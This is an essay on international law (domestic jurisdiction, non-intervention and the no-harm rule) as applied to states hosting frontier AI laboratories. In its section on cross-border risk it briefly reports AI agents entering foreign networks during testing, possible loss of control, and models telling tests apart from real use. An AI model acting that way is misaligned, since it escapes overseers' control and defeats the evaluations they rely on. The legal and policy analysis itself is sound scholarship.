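# Domestic jurisdiction, non-intervention and the no-harm rule in national decisions about frontier AI

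## The question and the legal terms it needs

International law leaves each state free to decide many matters for itself and forbids other states from coercing it on those matters. It also forbids a state from letting its territory become a source of serious harm to others. It is unsettled how these rules apply to research on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

In its simplest form, the dispute is between a state that hosts the laboratories building the most capable AI and a state that has no such laboratories. The second state's government says the work endangers its people, because a system could escape its developers' control, or criminals could steal it and use it to attack the state's hospitals. The host government replies that research on its own soil, by its own companies and under its own laws, is its own affair. Both appeal to sovereignty, which means a state's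 supreme authority over its territory and its independence from every other state. The host claims authority over what happens in its laboratories, while the other government claims a right not to suffer damage from outside. Sovereignty alone therefore cannot settle the dispute, and the two governments have to argue from narrower rules.

Three legal terms matter most here. Domestic jurisdiction (also called the reserved domain, or *domaine réservé*) covers the matters that international law leaves each state free to decide. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter turns this idea into a limit on the UN. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another over those same matters, meaning to use pressure to deprive it of its free choice. The no-harm rule forbids a state to cause serious harm to other states or to allow such harm from its territory. Lawyers usually trace this rule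 to an arbitration over fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada.

Domestic jurisdiction and non-intervention protect the host state's choice, while the no-harm rule limits it. A matter stays in the reserved domain only so far as the state owes no international obligation about it, so whether the no-harm rule applies affects how far the other two protect the host. If the rule applies to AI laboratories, it limits the host's freedom to that extent, though the host still chooses how to comply, and a foreign complaint about them is a claim of legal right. If it does not apply, the host can validly answer that the laboratories are its own affair, and foreign pressure that amounts to coercion is unlawful.

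### Treaty, custom and the World Court

International obligations come mostly from treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Treaties will give the second state little help on AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's survey of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 took part in all of them and more than a hundred states took part in none. A state that took part in none will have to base its case mainly on custom.

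Customary international law is unwritten. It arises when states generally behave in a certain way in the belief that the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law, treats both elements as necessary in its *Identification of customary international law* (2018). For example, governments almost everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, but this is not a legal rule because none believes the law requires it. Similarly, if a dozen governments test new AI models before release because their ministers find it prudent, the practice does not become a rule until they also treat testing as a legal duty to other states.

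The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* are not a treaty either. According to the Commission's summary, the General Assembly only took note of them in December 2018. Their authority comes from their method, which the Commission describes as the one that states, international courts and most scholars already use.

Custom binds states that have signed no treaty, which is a large advantage for a complaining state. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system applies to all states, including those outside the climate treaties. The Court rejected some governments' argument that these detailed and carefully negotiated treaties had displaced custom, because it found no conflict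 between the two and no sign that the parties had meant one to exclude the other. On that reasoning, a future AI treaty would leave customary duties in place unless its terms conflicted with them or its drafters meant to replace them.

A state can stay outside a customary rule as a "persistent objector", but only if it openly objects while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. A government that hosts leading laboratories and expects a new rule therefore has some reason to object early.

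Courts infer what a state believes the law to be from its statements and votes. In 1986 the Court treated states' adoption of the Declaration on Friendly Relations, a 1970 General Assembly resolution, as an indication of their *opinio juris*. In 2025 it reasoned the same way about the duty to co-operate in protecting the environment, and found that duty to be customary law.

The climate ruling is an advisory opinion, which has a different force from a judgment. Owada (2011), in *Speech by H.E. Judge Hisashi Owada*, explained the difference to the legal advisers of UN member states while he was the Court's president. A judgment decides a dispute between states and binds only those states, in that case only. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN organ or agency and binds nobody, not even the body that asked. At the time of the speech, 21 bodies could request an opinion, but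 individual states cannot. Owada still thought that such opinions carry great persuasive weight as authoritative statements of the law. He was speaking in a personal capacity, and a president of the Court has little reason to understate the weight of its opinions, but governments do constantly cite them in their arguments.

So a state breaks the law by failing to perform the customary duty that the Court described in its climate opinion, if that duty exists, and not by ignoring the opinion itself. For the second state in the AI dispute, the opinion is strong evidence of what custom requires about greenhouse gases, but weaker evidence about anything else. The judges confined themselves to existing law, declined to rule on any particular state's responsibility, and were not asked about technology.

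### When a state answers for a private laboratory

If a duty exists, the second state must still show that the first has broken it. The rules on state responsibility determine when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrong when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Court of Justice regards these articles as reflecting customary international law in many respects.

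Attribution is the obstacle in the AI case because most laboratories are private. A state acts through its organs, such as ministries, courts, police and army. Private conduct counts as the state's own only in special situations, chiefly where the state instructs, directs or controls it, where the law gives a firm governmental powers, or where the government later adopts the conduct as its own. A company's conduct is not attributed to a state merely because the company has offices there, pays taxes there or holds a licence. If a private firm's model cripples a hospital network abroad, that alone does not make the firm's act the act of the host state. It would be the state's act if a ministry ran the model or directed the project.

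The host state can still be responsible, because a state also answers for its own omissions. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building. Nobody needs to show that the intruders were agents of the government. Most of the legal argument about AI laboratories is similar. The complaint would be that the host government failed to supervise the firm, whatever the status of the firm's own act. If the second state wants compensation, it must also prove that the failure caused the damage, in fact and in law.

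Some lawyers think that AI strains this scheme. In April 2026 Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argued that international law relies on identifiable actors, whereas harm from AI arises from interactions among code, data, firms and infrastructure across several jurisdictions. Attribution then remains formally possible but loses much of its substance. He proposes changing the law so that states' duty of care becomes continuous management of risk, with compulsory assessments before high-impact systems go into use. His diagnosis is persuasive for his example of trading algorithms that set one another off in a market crash, where no single decision explains the result. It fits the training of a leading model less well, because training takes enormous computing facilities, few firms can afford them, and a host government can find out who those firms are.

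The status of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, is less clear. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues for reading the Commission's articles so that whatever an agent does counts as the conduct of the state that deploys it. The paper sets aside agents that private actors deploy, such as a model that a commercial laboratory is testing. For those agents, the embassy reasoning remains the main basis for holding the host state responsible.

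How much the host must do depends on whether it has a duty of result or a duty of conduct. A dog owner with a duty of result is in breach as soon as his dog bites a neighbour, however good his fence. If he has only a duty of conduct, the neighbour must also show that he failed to take proper care, for example by leaving the gate open or letting the fence rot. The duty to prevent harm to other states is a duty of conduct. The International Court of Justice said in the climate opinion that a state is not responsible merely because the desired result was not achieved, but is responsible if it failed to take all measures within its power to prevent the harm. Lawyers call this standard of care due diligence, and what it requires varies with the circumstances and the state's means.

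The Court warned against overstating the contrast between duties of conduct and duties of result. Some obligations have features of both, and a duty of conduct is not necessarily less demanding. The 1992 UN climate convention contains both kinds. Its parties must compile and publish inventories of their emissions, which is a duty of result, and must make proper efforts to limit climate change, which is a duty of conduct. A treaty on AI could likewise combine a fixed duty to report large training projects with a duty of care in supervising them.

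### Frontier AI research and how its risks cross borders

Frontier AI research here means the training, testing and internal use of the most capable AI models, before and apart from their public release. The definition includes internal use because developers use new models for their own programming and research, sometimes well before any customer sees them. These models are general-purpose and can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in biology.

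Companies do most of this work, and most of the leading ones are in the United States and China. Universities once led, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models listed in Stanford's AI Index, according to figures Chesterman cites. In 2021 Google spent some $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, about as much as the US government gave to all non-defence academic research on AI. Public supervision was still limited at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Any legal duty to supervise frontier research would therefore fall on a handful of host states and be owed to nearly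 every other state.

Harm from this research can reach another country by at least four routes. One is the theft or copying of the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers anywhere, where the developer cannot monitor it. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A stolen copy poses the same problems, but in that case the host state's failure, if there was one, would lie in poor security at a laboratory on its territory.

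Misuse abroad does not require theft, because a customer in one country can use a model in another to attack a third. The evidence for this kind of misuse is comparatively firm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI by the end of 2025, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. A host government can reply that misuse mostly involves products on the market, so complaints about it concern sales more than research. This reply is only partly convincing, because a developer creates the dangerous capability during research and has the first chance to detect it then.

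Agents can also act on foreign systems directly. In several incidents in 2026, agents with internet access entered computer networks in other countries while their developers were still testing them. Because agents act on their own, people have less time to step in before a mistake does damage. Of the four routes, this one is most like the smelter and river disputes in older law, because something leaves one state's territory and does harm in another's without a foreign criminal's involvement.

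The last route is loss of control, which the same report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The effects could be worldwide, and the host's own population would be among the victims. The report concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models have become much more capable since, so that conclusion is dated. The report also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a laboratory, and a government relying on its tests, could miss a dangerous capability.

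Loss of control, like climate change, could affect every state. The International Court of Justice called climate change a universal risk to all states, and it could treat that risk as "indisputably established" because it had decades of measurements. The evidence for loss of control is weaker, since it still comes largely from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

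## What Article 2(7) of the UN Charter leaves to each state

A government that wants the United Nations to keep out of its affairs usually cites Article 2(7) of the Charter. A survey by the United Nations (2020) of the Security Council's practice in 2019 covers letters that expressly invoked the clause. A state that hosts AI laboratories could also cite it if the General Assembly took up a complaint about them. How much the clause would help depends on its wording and on what counts as a domestic matter, which has long been disputed.

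### The wording of the clause

Under Article 2(7), nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to "intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" or requires member states to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. The article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which gives the Security Council its powers against threats to the peace.

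Article 2(7) restrains the UN. It mentions member states only in exempting them from a duty, and the French jurist Gilbert Guillaume, quoted in *The principle of non-intervention in international law* (Mingashang, 2025), says its drafting history supports this reading. *The Development of the Principle of Non-Intervention in International Jurisprudence* (Budzianowska, 2025) describes the clause as an explicit restraint on members as well, which is hard to square with the text. Mingashang reaches a similar result by a better argument, reasoning that if the UN may not intervene, its members surely may not either. Guillaume noted that some governments took this view. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because a separate customary rule forbids states to coerce one another over domestic matters.

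The meaning of "intervene" matters more, and the Charter does not define it. On a narrow reading, only coercion counts as intervention, so the General Assembly can debate and recommend freely. But the UN's coercive powers lie almost entirely in Chapter VII, which Article 2(7) exempts, so the article would forbid almost nothing. On a broad reading, even a debate counts. The Soviet Union argued this in 1948, when the Assembly proposed to discuss the Soviet refusal to let the Russian wives of foreigners leave the country. But delegates can hardly find out whether a matter is domestic without discussing it.

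UN organs never settled the point. They debated and made recommendations, often without explaining whether they did so because they thought the matter was not domestic or because they thought a recommendation was not intervention. Verdross (1968), in *The Plea of Domestic Jurisdiction before an International Tribunal*, complained that these two questions were so often confused that one cannot always tell why the UN acted.

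The Institut de Droit international, a private society of international lawyers, took a more cautious position in its 1954 resolution *La détermination du domaine réservé et ses effets*. The resolution allows an international organisation to draft treaties on domestic matters, address general recommendations to all states, and help quarrelling governments reach a friendly settlement. On this view, the Assembly could urge all states to give citizenship to stateless children, but the resolution does not similarly permit it to tell one named state to rewrite its citizenship law.

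The exception for Chapter VII covers only enforcement measures. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, pressed for that limit at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments completed the Charter. He feared that an aggressor might threaten war over another country's immigration laws and so prompt the Security Council to recommend concessions. Such a recommendation therefore falls outside the exception.

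Once the Security Council orders enforcement under Chapter VII, a state cannot object that the matter is domestic. Ziegler's *Domaine Réservé* (2013) calls Chapter VII potentially the most far-reaching reduction of the reserved domain, because the Council has read "threat to the peace" more widely than the drafters imagined. The Council has used these powers to rebuild governments in Kosovo and East Timor and to set up criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Any of the five permanent members can veto such measures, including measures against itself.

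### Why "solely" became "essentially"

Article 2(7) descends from Article 15(8) of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Under Article 15(8), a party to a dispute could claim that the subject of the dispute was "by international law" a matter "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of that party. If the League's Council agreed, it had to report this finding and make no recommendation.

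The great powers' first draft of the Charter, written at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, kept both "solely" and "by international law". It also confined the clause to the chapter on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Institut de Droit international's *La compétence nationale des États* records that Bolivia wanted to delete the clause, while Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Czechoslovakia, among others, wanted to keep the principle and define it more precisely.

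The conference instead moved the clause to the Charter's opening principles, so that it covered all of the UN's work. It also replaced "solely" with "essentially" and dropped the reference to international law. Governments wanted protection against the new organisation's broad mandate, which included employment, health, education and human rights. Evatt explained that more matters are "essentially" domestic than "solely" domestic. John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the American delegation, reported that it seemed better to look to the heart of a matter than to decide whether it was domestic in every respect.

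*United States Attitude Toward Domestic Jurisdiction in the United Nations* (1959) holds the United States largely responsible for the domestic jurisdiction limits on both the League of Nations and the UN. *The Commonwealth and the Concept of Domestic Jurisdiction* spreads the responsibility more widely, since Australia's Evatt was as active as Dulles in broadening the clause.

The jurist Hans Kelsen argued that the new words let a state admit that a treaty bound it on some matter and still maintain that the matter was "essentially" its own. Belgium's delegate at San Francisco had read the draft the same way. On this reading, the Charter protects a government even from UN questions about its promises to other states.

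Ziegler explains the change differently. On his account, hardly any field was still wholly domestic by 1945, so a clause about matters "solely" domestic would soon have covered nothing, and the drafters chose a vaguer word so that it would still apply. The first account is stronger as history, because Evatt and Dulles both described the change as an enlargement. But Ziegler's better describes what followed. Verdross, who accepts that the drafters meant to protect states more fully, found that in UN practice the result was the opposite from the beginning.

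### The legal test: is there an international obligation?

Legally, a matter is domestic only to the extent that no international obligation governs it. The leading case is *Nationality Decrees in Tunis and Morocco* (*Advisory Opinion No. 4*, 1923), from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

In November 1921 France issued nationality decrees for Tunis and the French zone of Morocco, both protectorates that kept their own rulers under French control. The decrees made a person born there French if one parent had also been born there and was subject, as a foreigner, to the French courts. This applied to Maltese families in Tunis, who were British subjects. Britain protested in January 1922 and asked for arbitration. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, refused, saying that nationality was too closely connected with the constitution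 of a state to be arbitrated. When Britain took the dispute to the League's Council, France invoked Article 15(8), and the two governments agreed to let the Court decide whether the clause applied.

The judges held that some matters are solely domestic even though they "may very closely concern the interests of more than one State", because international law does not in principle regulate them. Whether a matter qualifies is "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. In 1923, nationality was one of these domestic matters.

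France still lost, because the Court reasoned that a state that is generally free to regulate a subject remains bound by its particular promises about it. If a state has undertaken an obligation to another state about nationality, a dispute over that obligation is international. The obligation narrows the reserved domain only in relation to states that can invoke it. Britain might therefore have a legal complaint about a decree that a state without such a treaty could not object to.

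The Court required Britain, as the complaining state, to show legal grounds that justified the "provisional conclusion" that they mattered to the dispute and that France's right to act depended on their validity or meaning. Bringing the dispute to the League or citing a treaty was not enough, but Britain did not have to prove its claim. Requiring proof would have forced the judges to decide the whole dispute just to find out whether the Council could consider it.

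Britain met this standard on several grounds. Its treaties with Morocco (1856) and Tunis (1875) gave British subjects partial immunity from local authority, though France replied that changed circumstances had ended them. Britain also relied on a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to treat it as well as any other country, to claim the benefit of an 1896 convention that preserved the nationality of Italians in Tunis. France's power to legislate for a protectorate depended on treaties and on recognition by other states. The Court considered each of these points enough by itself to make the dispute international, but added that this did not decide whether France had the right to issue the decrees. The two governments later settled the Tunisian question by agreement and reserved their rights over Morocco.

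In 1954 the Institut de Droit international used this reasoning to define the reserved domain as the state activities in which international law does not bind the state's competence. The extent of the domain therefore varies as the law develops. Under the same resolution, a state that concludes a treaty on a domestic matter can no longer plead the reserved domain against another party on questions of the treaty's interpretation or application. This rule contradicts Kelsen's reading of "essentially".

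By then the new wording had come before the International Court of Justice in *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950). The three countries had promised to respect human rights in their peace treaties after the Second World War. Several Allied powers accused them of breaking that promise and called for the commissions that the treaties provided for such disputes, but the three governments refused to appoint their members. When the General Assembly asked the Court whether they were obliged to do so, they objected that the UN was intervening in their domestic affairs.

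The Court rejected the objection. It held that interpreting the terms of a treaty for this purpose was a question of international law and so could not be an essentially domestic one. The change from "solely" to "essentially" made no difference to the result. The ruling is narrower than writers sometimes suggest. The Assembly had asked only about the procedure for settling disputes, and the Court expressly declined to consider the charges themselves. It did not hold that a government's treatment of its own citizens is an international matter where no treaty covers it.

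The legal test still leaves many matters to states. According to Ziegler, the structure of a political system and how a government comes to power remain domestic in principle, although human rights law has placed some limits on them. In 1970 the International Court of Justice described the rules on the creation and status of companies as essentially domestic. A state's use of its own territory was once also a core part of domestic jurisdiction, but international rules increasingly limit it where the effects cross a border.

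The main objection to the test is that it favours governments that refuse to sign treaties. A government that signs no treaty on a subject keeps that subject domestic, however much its neighbours suffer, while one that signs is answerable for its commitments. Customary law binds states without a treaty, but it only partly answers this objection, because it usually forms slowly and exempts persistent objectors. The problem may therefore remain in a field with little state practice.

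A second difficulty is that the definition describes the reserved domain only as whatever international law does not govern. A full account would therefore require a survey of all international law, including every treaty the state has made. This makes the test a poor guide to whole fields such as "nationality" or "the economy". It works better in a specific dispute, where lawyers can ask whether one state owes the other any obligation on the point at issue.

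Verdross objected on different grounds. He wrote that the 1954 definition might be sound doctrine, but that the Covenant, the Charter and governments' own declarations use different words for different purposes, so no single definition fits them all. A court and the General Assembly might therefore disagree about whether a matter falls within domestic jurisdiction and both be right. He was thinking of the Assembly's habit of taking up matters on which no binding rule yet existed.

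### The political test: is the matter of international concern?

Under the political test, a matter stops being domestic once it is of international concern, even if the state has broken no rule. Evatt helped establish this idea in 1946, when he led a Security Council sub-committee on General Franco's regime in Spain. He took a much narrower view of what the clause protected than he had a year earlier, when he broadened it.

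The longest series of cases concerned South Africa. In 1946, India complained to the General Assembly about the treatment of people of Indian origin in South Africa. South Africa replied that they were its own citizens under its own parliament, and warned that small states would be the first to suffer if the Assembly could interfere. The Assembly went ahead despite this objection. It adopted resolutions on South Africa's racial policies in 1950 and 1952, and set up a commission to study the country's racial situation. When Britain supported South Africa's objection in committee, the Indian delegation replied, according to the United Nations record, that nobody could judge the UN's competence without considering the facts.

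The delegates invoked legal duties as well as concern. In another United Nations committee record, a speaker argued that South Africa could not plead Article 2(7) because the Charter itself bound it to respect human rights. The speaker added that South Africa also had obligations under the international mandate by which it governed a neighbouring territory. The apartheid debates are therefore weaker evidence for the political test than they seem, because many of the governments that voted against South Africa could have accepted the legal test and read the Charter's human rights provisions as binding.

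The debates on colonies followed a similar course. France maintained that Algeria was part of France, and its delegation walked out in 1955 when the Assembly put Algeria on its agenda by a single vote. Portugal called Angola and Mozambique overseas provinces, but in 1960 the Assembly listed them as territories on which Portugal had to report. Here too the majority relied partly on a treaty duty, the Charter's requirement that members send the UN information about territories that do not yet govern themselves. The two sides disagreed over who could decide whether a province was really a colony. The UN went further over Southern Rhodesia. After the territory's white minority declared independence in 1965, the Security Council found that the situation, if it continued, threatened international peace, and a year later it ordered sanctions under Chapter VII.

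Verdross used the case of the Russian wives, a clearer example of the political test, to separate the two approaches. In April 1949 the Assembly declared that the Soviet restrictions on the wives' leaving the country did not conform with the Charter, and recommended that the Soviet Union withdraw them. It relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted four months earlier, which includes the right to leave one's country. The Declaration was not binding, and Verdross knew of no other rule at the time that obliged a state to let its citizens leave. In his view, an international court would therefore have had to accept the Soviet objection, which the Assembly rejected.

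To explain the difference, he argued that states can move a matter out of the domestic sphere either by agreeing on binding rules about it or by authorising an international body to make recommendations on it. The Charter did the second for human rights. Until binding rules appeared, the Assembly could discuss and recommend, but a state that ignored its recommendations broke no law. This is a useful middle position because it still requires some agreement by states, such as a Charter provision, before the UN takes up a subject. But the limit is loose, because the same provision also covers international economic, social and health problems, and a determined majority could fit most subjects under one of those headings.

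The chief objection to the political test is that a majority can take any matter away from a state by declaring itself concerned. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought this had already happened. In his account, the UN rejected pleas of domestic jurisdiction as soon as political considerations seemed to justify taking up a case that affected a state's rights or essential interests. Verdross did not go so far, but he conceded that individual members changed their attitude from case to case. Other writers proposed a higher threshold, under which the UN could act only on flagrant, widespread and systematic abuse of human rights. This threshold is sensible, but the Assembly did not apply it to the case of the Russian wives, which affected relatively few people.

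The 1923 opinion contains an older argument against the political test. The Permanent Court of International Justice observed that, without a reserved domain, a country's internal affairs could come before the League "directly they appeared to affect the interests of another country". The Covenant's drafters had meant to prevent that. The Charter's drafters removed the words this reasoning relied on, but they did so to give states more protection.

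Defenders of the political test can reply that international concern about a matter usually comes before law on it. Ziegler describes a recurring pattern in which trade, migration, new technologies or environmental damage make states depend more on one another, and new rules follow. If the UN could discuss only what the law already covered, it could not begin making such rules. This is a good argument for letting the UN debate a matter and make general recommendations. It is a weaker argument for singling out one state, and it does not show that the state has broken any obligation.

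### The treatment of a minority under both tests

Germany's persecution of its Jewish citizens in 1933 shows how far the tests can differ. Almost no international rule then protected people against their own government, so on the legal test the new anti-Jewish laws were Germany's own affair everywhere except Upper Silesia, where a 1922 convention between Germany and Poland protected minorities. Franz Bernheim, a Jewish resident of the region, petitioned the League of Nations under the convention after he lost his job. Germany had to concede that its discriminatory laws could not apply there, and Jews in the region kept some protection until the convention expired in 1937.

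The persecution was plainly of international concern on the political test, because thousands of refugees had entered neighbouring countries that already had high unemployment. But governments did not feel free to argue from that. Ziegler quotes a speaker at the League in September 1933 who said he had no wish to examine why these people had fled, or to interfere in matters under Germany's sovereignty. For his government, the refugees were "a purely technical problem". This is the strongest case against the interwar legal test, which let other states discuss the refugees but not the persecution that had driven them out.

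If a government similarly persecuted a minority today, both tests would give the same answer. Human rights treaties and custom now prohibit such treatment, though the prohibition came too late for the people whose suffering had prompted the concern. In Ziegler's view, nobody would still claim that a state's respect for the human rights of its own population is a domestic matter.

The legal and political tests still give different results for milder measures. Suppose a government makes the majority's language the only language of its civil service, without breaking any treaty or any rule against discrimination, and a neighbouring country where the minority's language is the national one objects. The choice remains domestic under the legal test however strongly the neighbour objects, but under the political test the objection may be enough to take the choice out of domestic jurisdiction if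 the neighbour can gather the votes.

### Who decides when a state pleads the clause

The Covenant left the League's Council to decide whether a matter was domestic. The Charter does not assign that decision to anyone, so each UN organ decides for itself, usually by voting on whether to put an item on the agenda or adopt a resolution. In 1946, South Africa's allies proposed that the Assembly first ask the International Court of Justice whether the Indian complaint was domestic, but the Assembly voted the proposal down. Its rejection made the political test much easier to apply, because governments with a stake in the dispute were also deciding whether the UN could hear it.

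In its 1954 resolution, the Institut de Droit international called the question of whether a matter is domestic eminently suitable for an international court. That seems right, since under the legal test the answer depends on what legal obligations exist and what they mean. But the International Court of Justice can give a binding judgment only where both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and some acceptances exclude domestic matters. Verdross found two kinds of exclusion in the declarations of the 1960s. Australia, Canada, France and Britain, among others, excluded disputes that were exclusively domestic "by international law", which left the Court to decide which disputes those were. The United States and several others excluded "essentially" domestic matters and reserved the right to decide for themselves which matters qualified.

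A state that reserves the right to decide which matters are domestic can defeat any claim by calling the matter domestic. Lawyers disputed whether such reservations were valid, because the Court's Statute gives it the power to settle disagreements about its jurisdiction. The Institut asked governments to leave the question to the Court in each case. Ziegler points out that whether international law governs a matter is itself a question of international law, and that the law would lose its meaning if each state could answer that question conclusively for itself.

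The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. In 1950, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to take part in advisory proceedings and argued that the Court could not proceed without their agreement. The Court answered that no state can block an opinion that a UN organ requests for its own guidance, because the opinion is not binding. A majority in the General Assembly could therefore ask the Court whether a matter is domestic, even if the state concerned objects. That state could still reject the answer, but it would then have to argue against the Court's reasoning as well as against other states.

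## Non-intervention: when outside pressure on a state's technology policy is unlawful

Article 2(7) restrains the United Nations, but pressure on a state's AI programme is more likely to come from other governments. A state facing such pressure has to rely on the customary rule of non-intervention, which binds other states directly but prohibits only coercion.

Because states breach the non-intervention rule only through coercion, governments are in one respect freer than the UN. According to Mingashang, Marco Roscini argues in *International Law and the Principle of Non-Intervention* (2024) that UN organs can breach Article 2(7) without coercing anyone. On that view, a General Assembly resolution condemning one state's AI laboratories might breach Article 2(7), while a government publishing the same condemnation would break no rule.

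### How the rule became custom

The rule developed first in Latin America, where governments wanted protection from foreign creditors and United States intervention. Budzianowska traces it from the Drago Doctrine of 1902, which rejected the use of force to collect a state's debts, to the Montevideo Convention of 1933. Under that treaty, no state has the right to intervene in another's internal or external affairs. The Charter of the Organization of American States also forbids economic or political coercion meant to "force the sovereign will of another State".

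The General Assembly extended the principle to all states in resolution 2131 of December 1965. The United States voted for the resolution but called it "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". In 1970 the Assembly repeated the essentials in resolution 2625, the Declaration on Friendly Relations, and described them as basic principles of international law. The United States made no such statement about that resolution. The International Court of Justice pointed to that difference in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), when it held that non-intervention is customary law even though the Charter does not spell it out.

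States often break the rule, but the Court found that it was still law because no government had claimed a general legal right to support an opposition in another country whose cause seemed deserving. Several governments had backed rebels abroad, and the United States had sometimes explained its interventions by the other country's ideology or foreign policy, but the Court treated these explanations as statements of policy rather than claims of legal right. In the Nicaragua case itself, the United States' only legal justification was collective self-defence, an old and accepted exception, and a government that excuses its conduct under existing rules does not support the creation of a new one.

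### The judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in 1979. The United States accused them of arming rebels in El Salvador and began to support the contras, armed groups fighting the new government, with money, training, weapons and intelligence. It also mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked ports and oil installations directly. Nicaragua sued, and the United States took no part in the stage of the case that decided these claims.

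The Court held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and bears on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its "political, economic, social and cultural system" or its foreign policy. A decision to fund, license or ban AI research fits easily within a state's choice of economic system, unless an international obligation limits that decision.

American support for the contras clearly met both conditions. The United States meant to coerce Nicaragua on matters that were Nicaragua's to decide, and it did so by helping armed groups that wanted to overthrow the Sandinista government. That was enough for the Court, which did not need to decide whether the United States also wanted to overthrow it. The judges held the United States responsible for supporting the contras but declined to treat everything the contras did as American conduct, since the evidence did not show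 that degree of control.

Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic breach of the non-intervention rule. The Court disagreed in a single sentence, saying it could not regard "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of" as a breach.

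This sentence is the best available authority on economic pressure, but it is weak because the Court gave no reasons and ruled only on the measures before it. Harsher measures might still breach the non-intervention rule. The finding is nevertheless hard to dismiss, because the United States had cut off trade with a much smaller economy, and President Reagan had told Congress that American policy consistently sought changes in the Nicaraguan government's behaviour. If that was lawful under the rule, most ordinary trade restrictions are too.

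Nicaragua won its claim against the embargo, but on the basis of a treaty. The Court observed that a state may stop trading with another whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. A 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation, and required a year's notice to end it. The United States gave that notice only on the day it announced the embargo.

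The treaty also made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The judges held that they could review whether a measure was necessary, because the text did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". The United States had criticised Nicaragua's policies for four years, and the judges found no evidence that those policies had become a threat to US essential security in May 1985. A state that loses access to foreign technology may therefore have a better case under a trade agreement than under the customary rule.

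### What counts as coercion

Neither the Court nor any treaty has defined coercion in general terms. The fullest evidence of governments' views is their statements on cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a page from a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, collects the positions of 27 states and the African Union, published between 2016 and 2024. Most adopt the two elements from the Nicaragua judgment, but they differ on what coercion means.

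Norway, the Netherlands and Italy, among others, understand coercion as compelling a state to do something, or to refrain from something, against its will. On this view, a foreign intelligence service coerces a state if it shuts down the country's power grid and offers to restore it once the government closes its largest AI laboratory. If the service instead secretly corrupts the laboratory's training data and asks for nothing, that is not coercion, because the government has not been forced into any decision.

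Britain rejected that limit in 2022. In its view, a state can be coerced when it loses control over a matter it is entitled to decide, even if nobody can identify a particular act it was forced into. Australia and New Zealand also define coercion by loss of control. On this reading, secretly corrupting the training data could be unlawful, provided the research counts as a governmental matter and the damage is serious.

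The African Union sets a lower threshold for coercion, which it defines as a policy designed "to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State". It says the pressure need not remove the state's freedom of choice completely. Costa Rica counts "significant political or economic pressure" as coercion. A threat to raise tariffs steeply unless a government closes a laboratory might qualify under either view, even though the government could refuse and accept the tariffs.

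The forced-choice reading fits the facts of the Nicaragua case well, since the United States wanted Nicaragua to change its policies. But it oddly puts a saboteur who makes no demand in a safer legal position than one who does. The loss-of-control reading avoids this problem and suits the Court's statement that such choices "must remain free ones". It can be too broad, however, because almost any damage reduces a government's control of something. Britain's own examples limit it, since they concern hospitals, energy supplies, the financial system and elections.

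Treating serious pressure as enough is hardest to reconcile with the Court's finding on the embargo. It would also bring much ordinary bargaining within the rule, since governments routinely threaten to withhold trade. Still, the African Union speaks for a whole continent, and custom depends on what states believe the law to be. If enough other governments took the same view and acted on it, the law could change accordingly.

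The statements also differ on whether intervention requires intention or success. Germany requires an intention to intervene, as does New Zealand, which would sometimes infer it from the effects. Costa Rica holds that coercive effects alone may be enough. Romania looks for a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target state, whereas the African Union would condemn a failed attempt. The Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Britain acknowledge that the definition is not yet settled.

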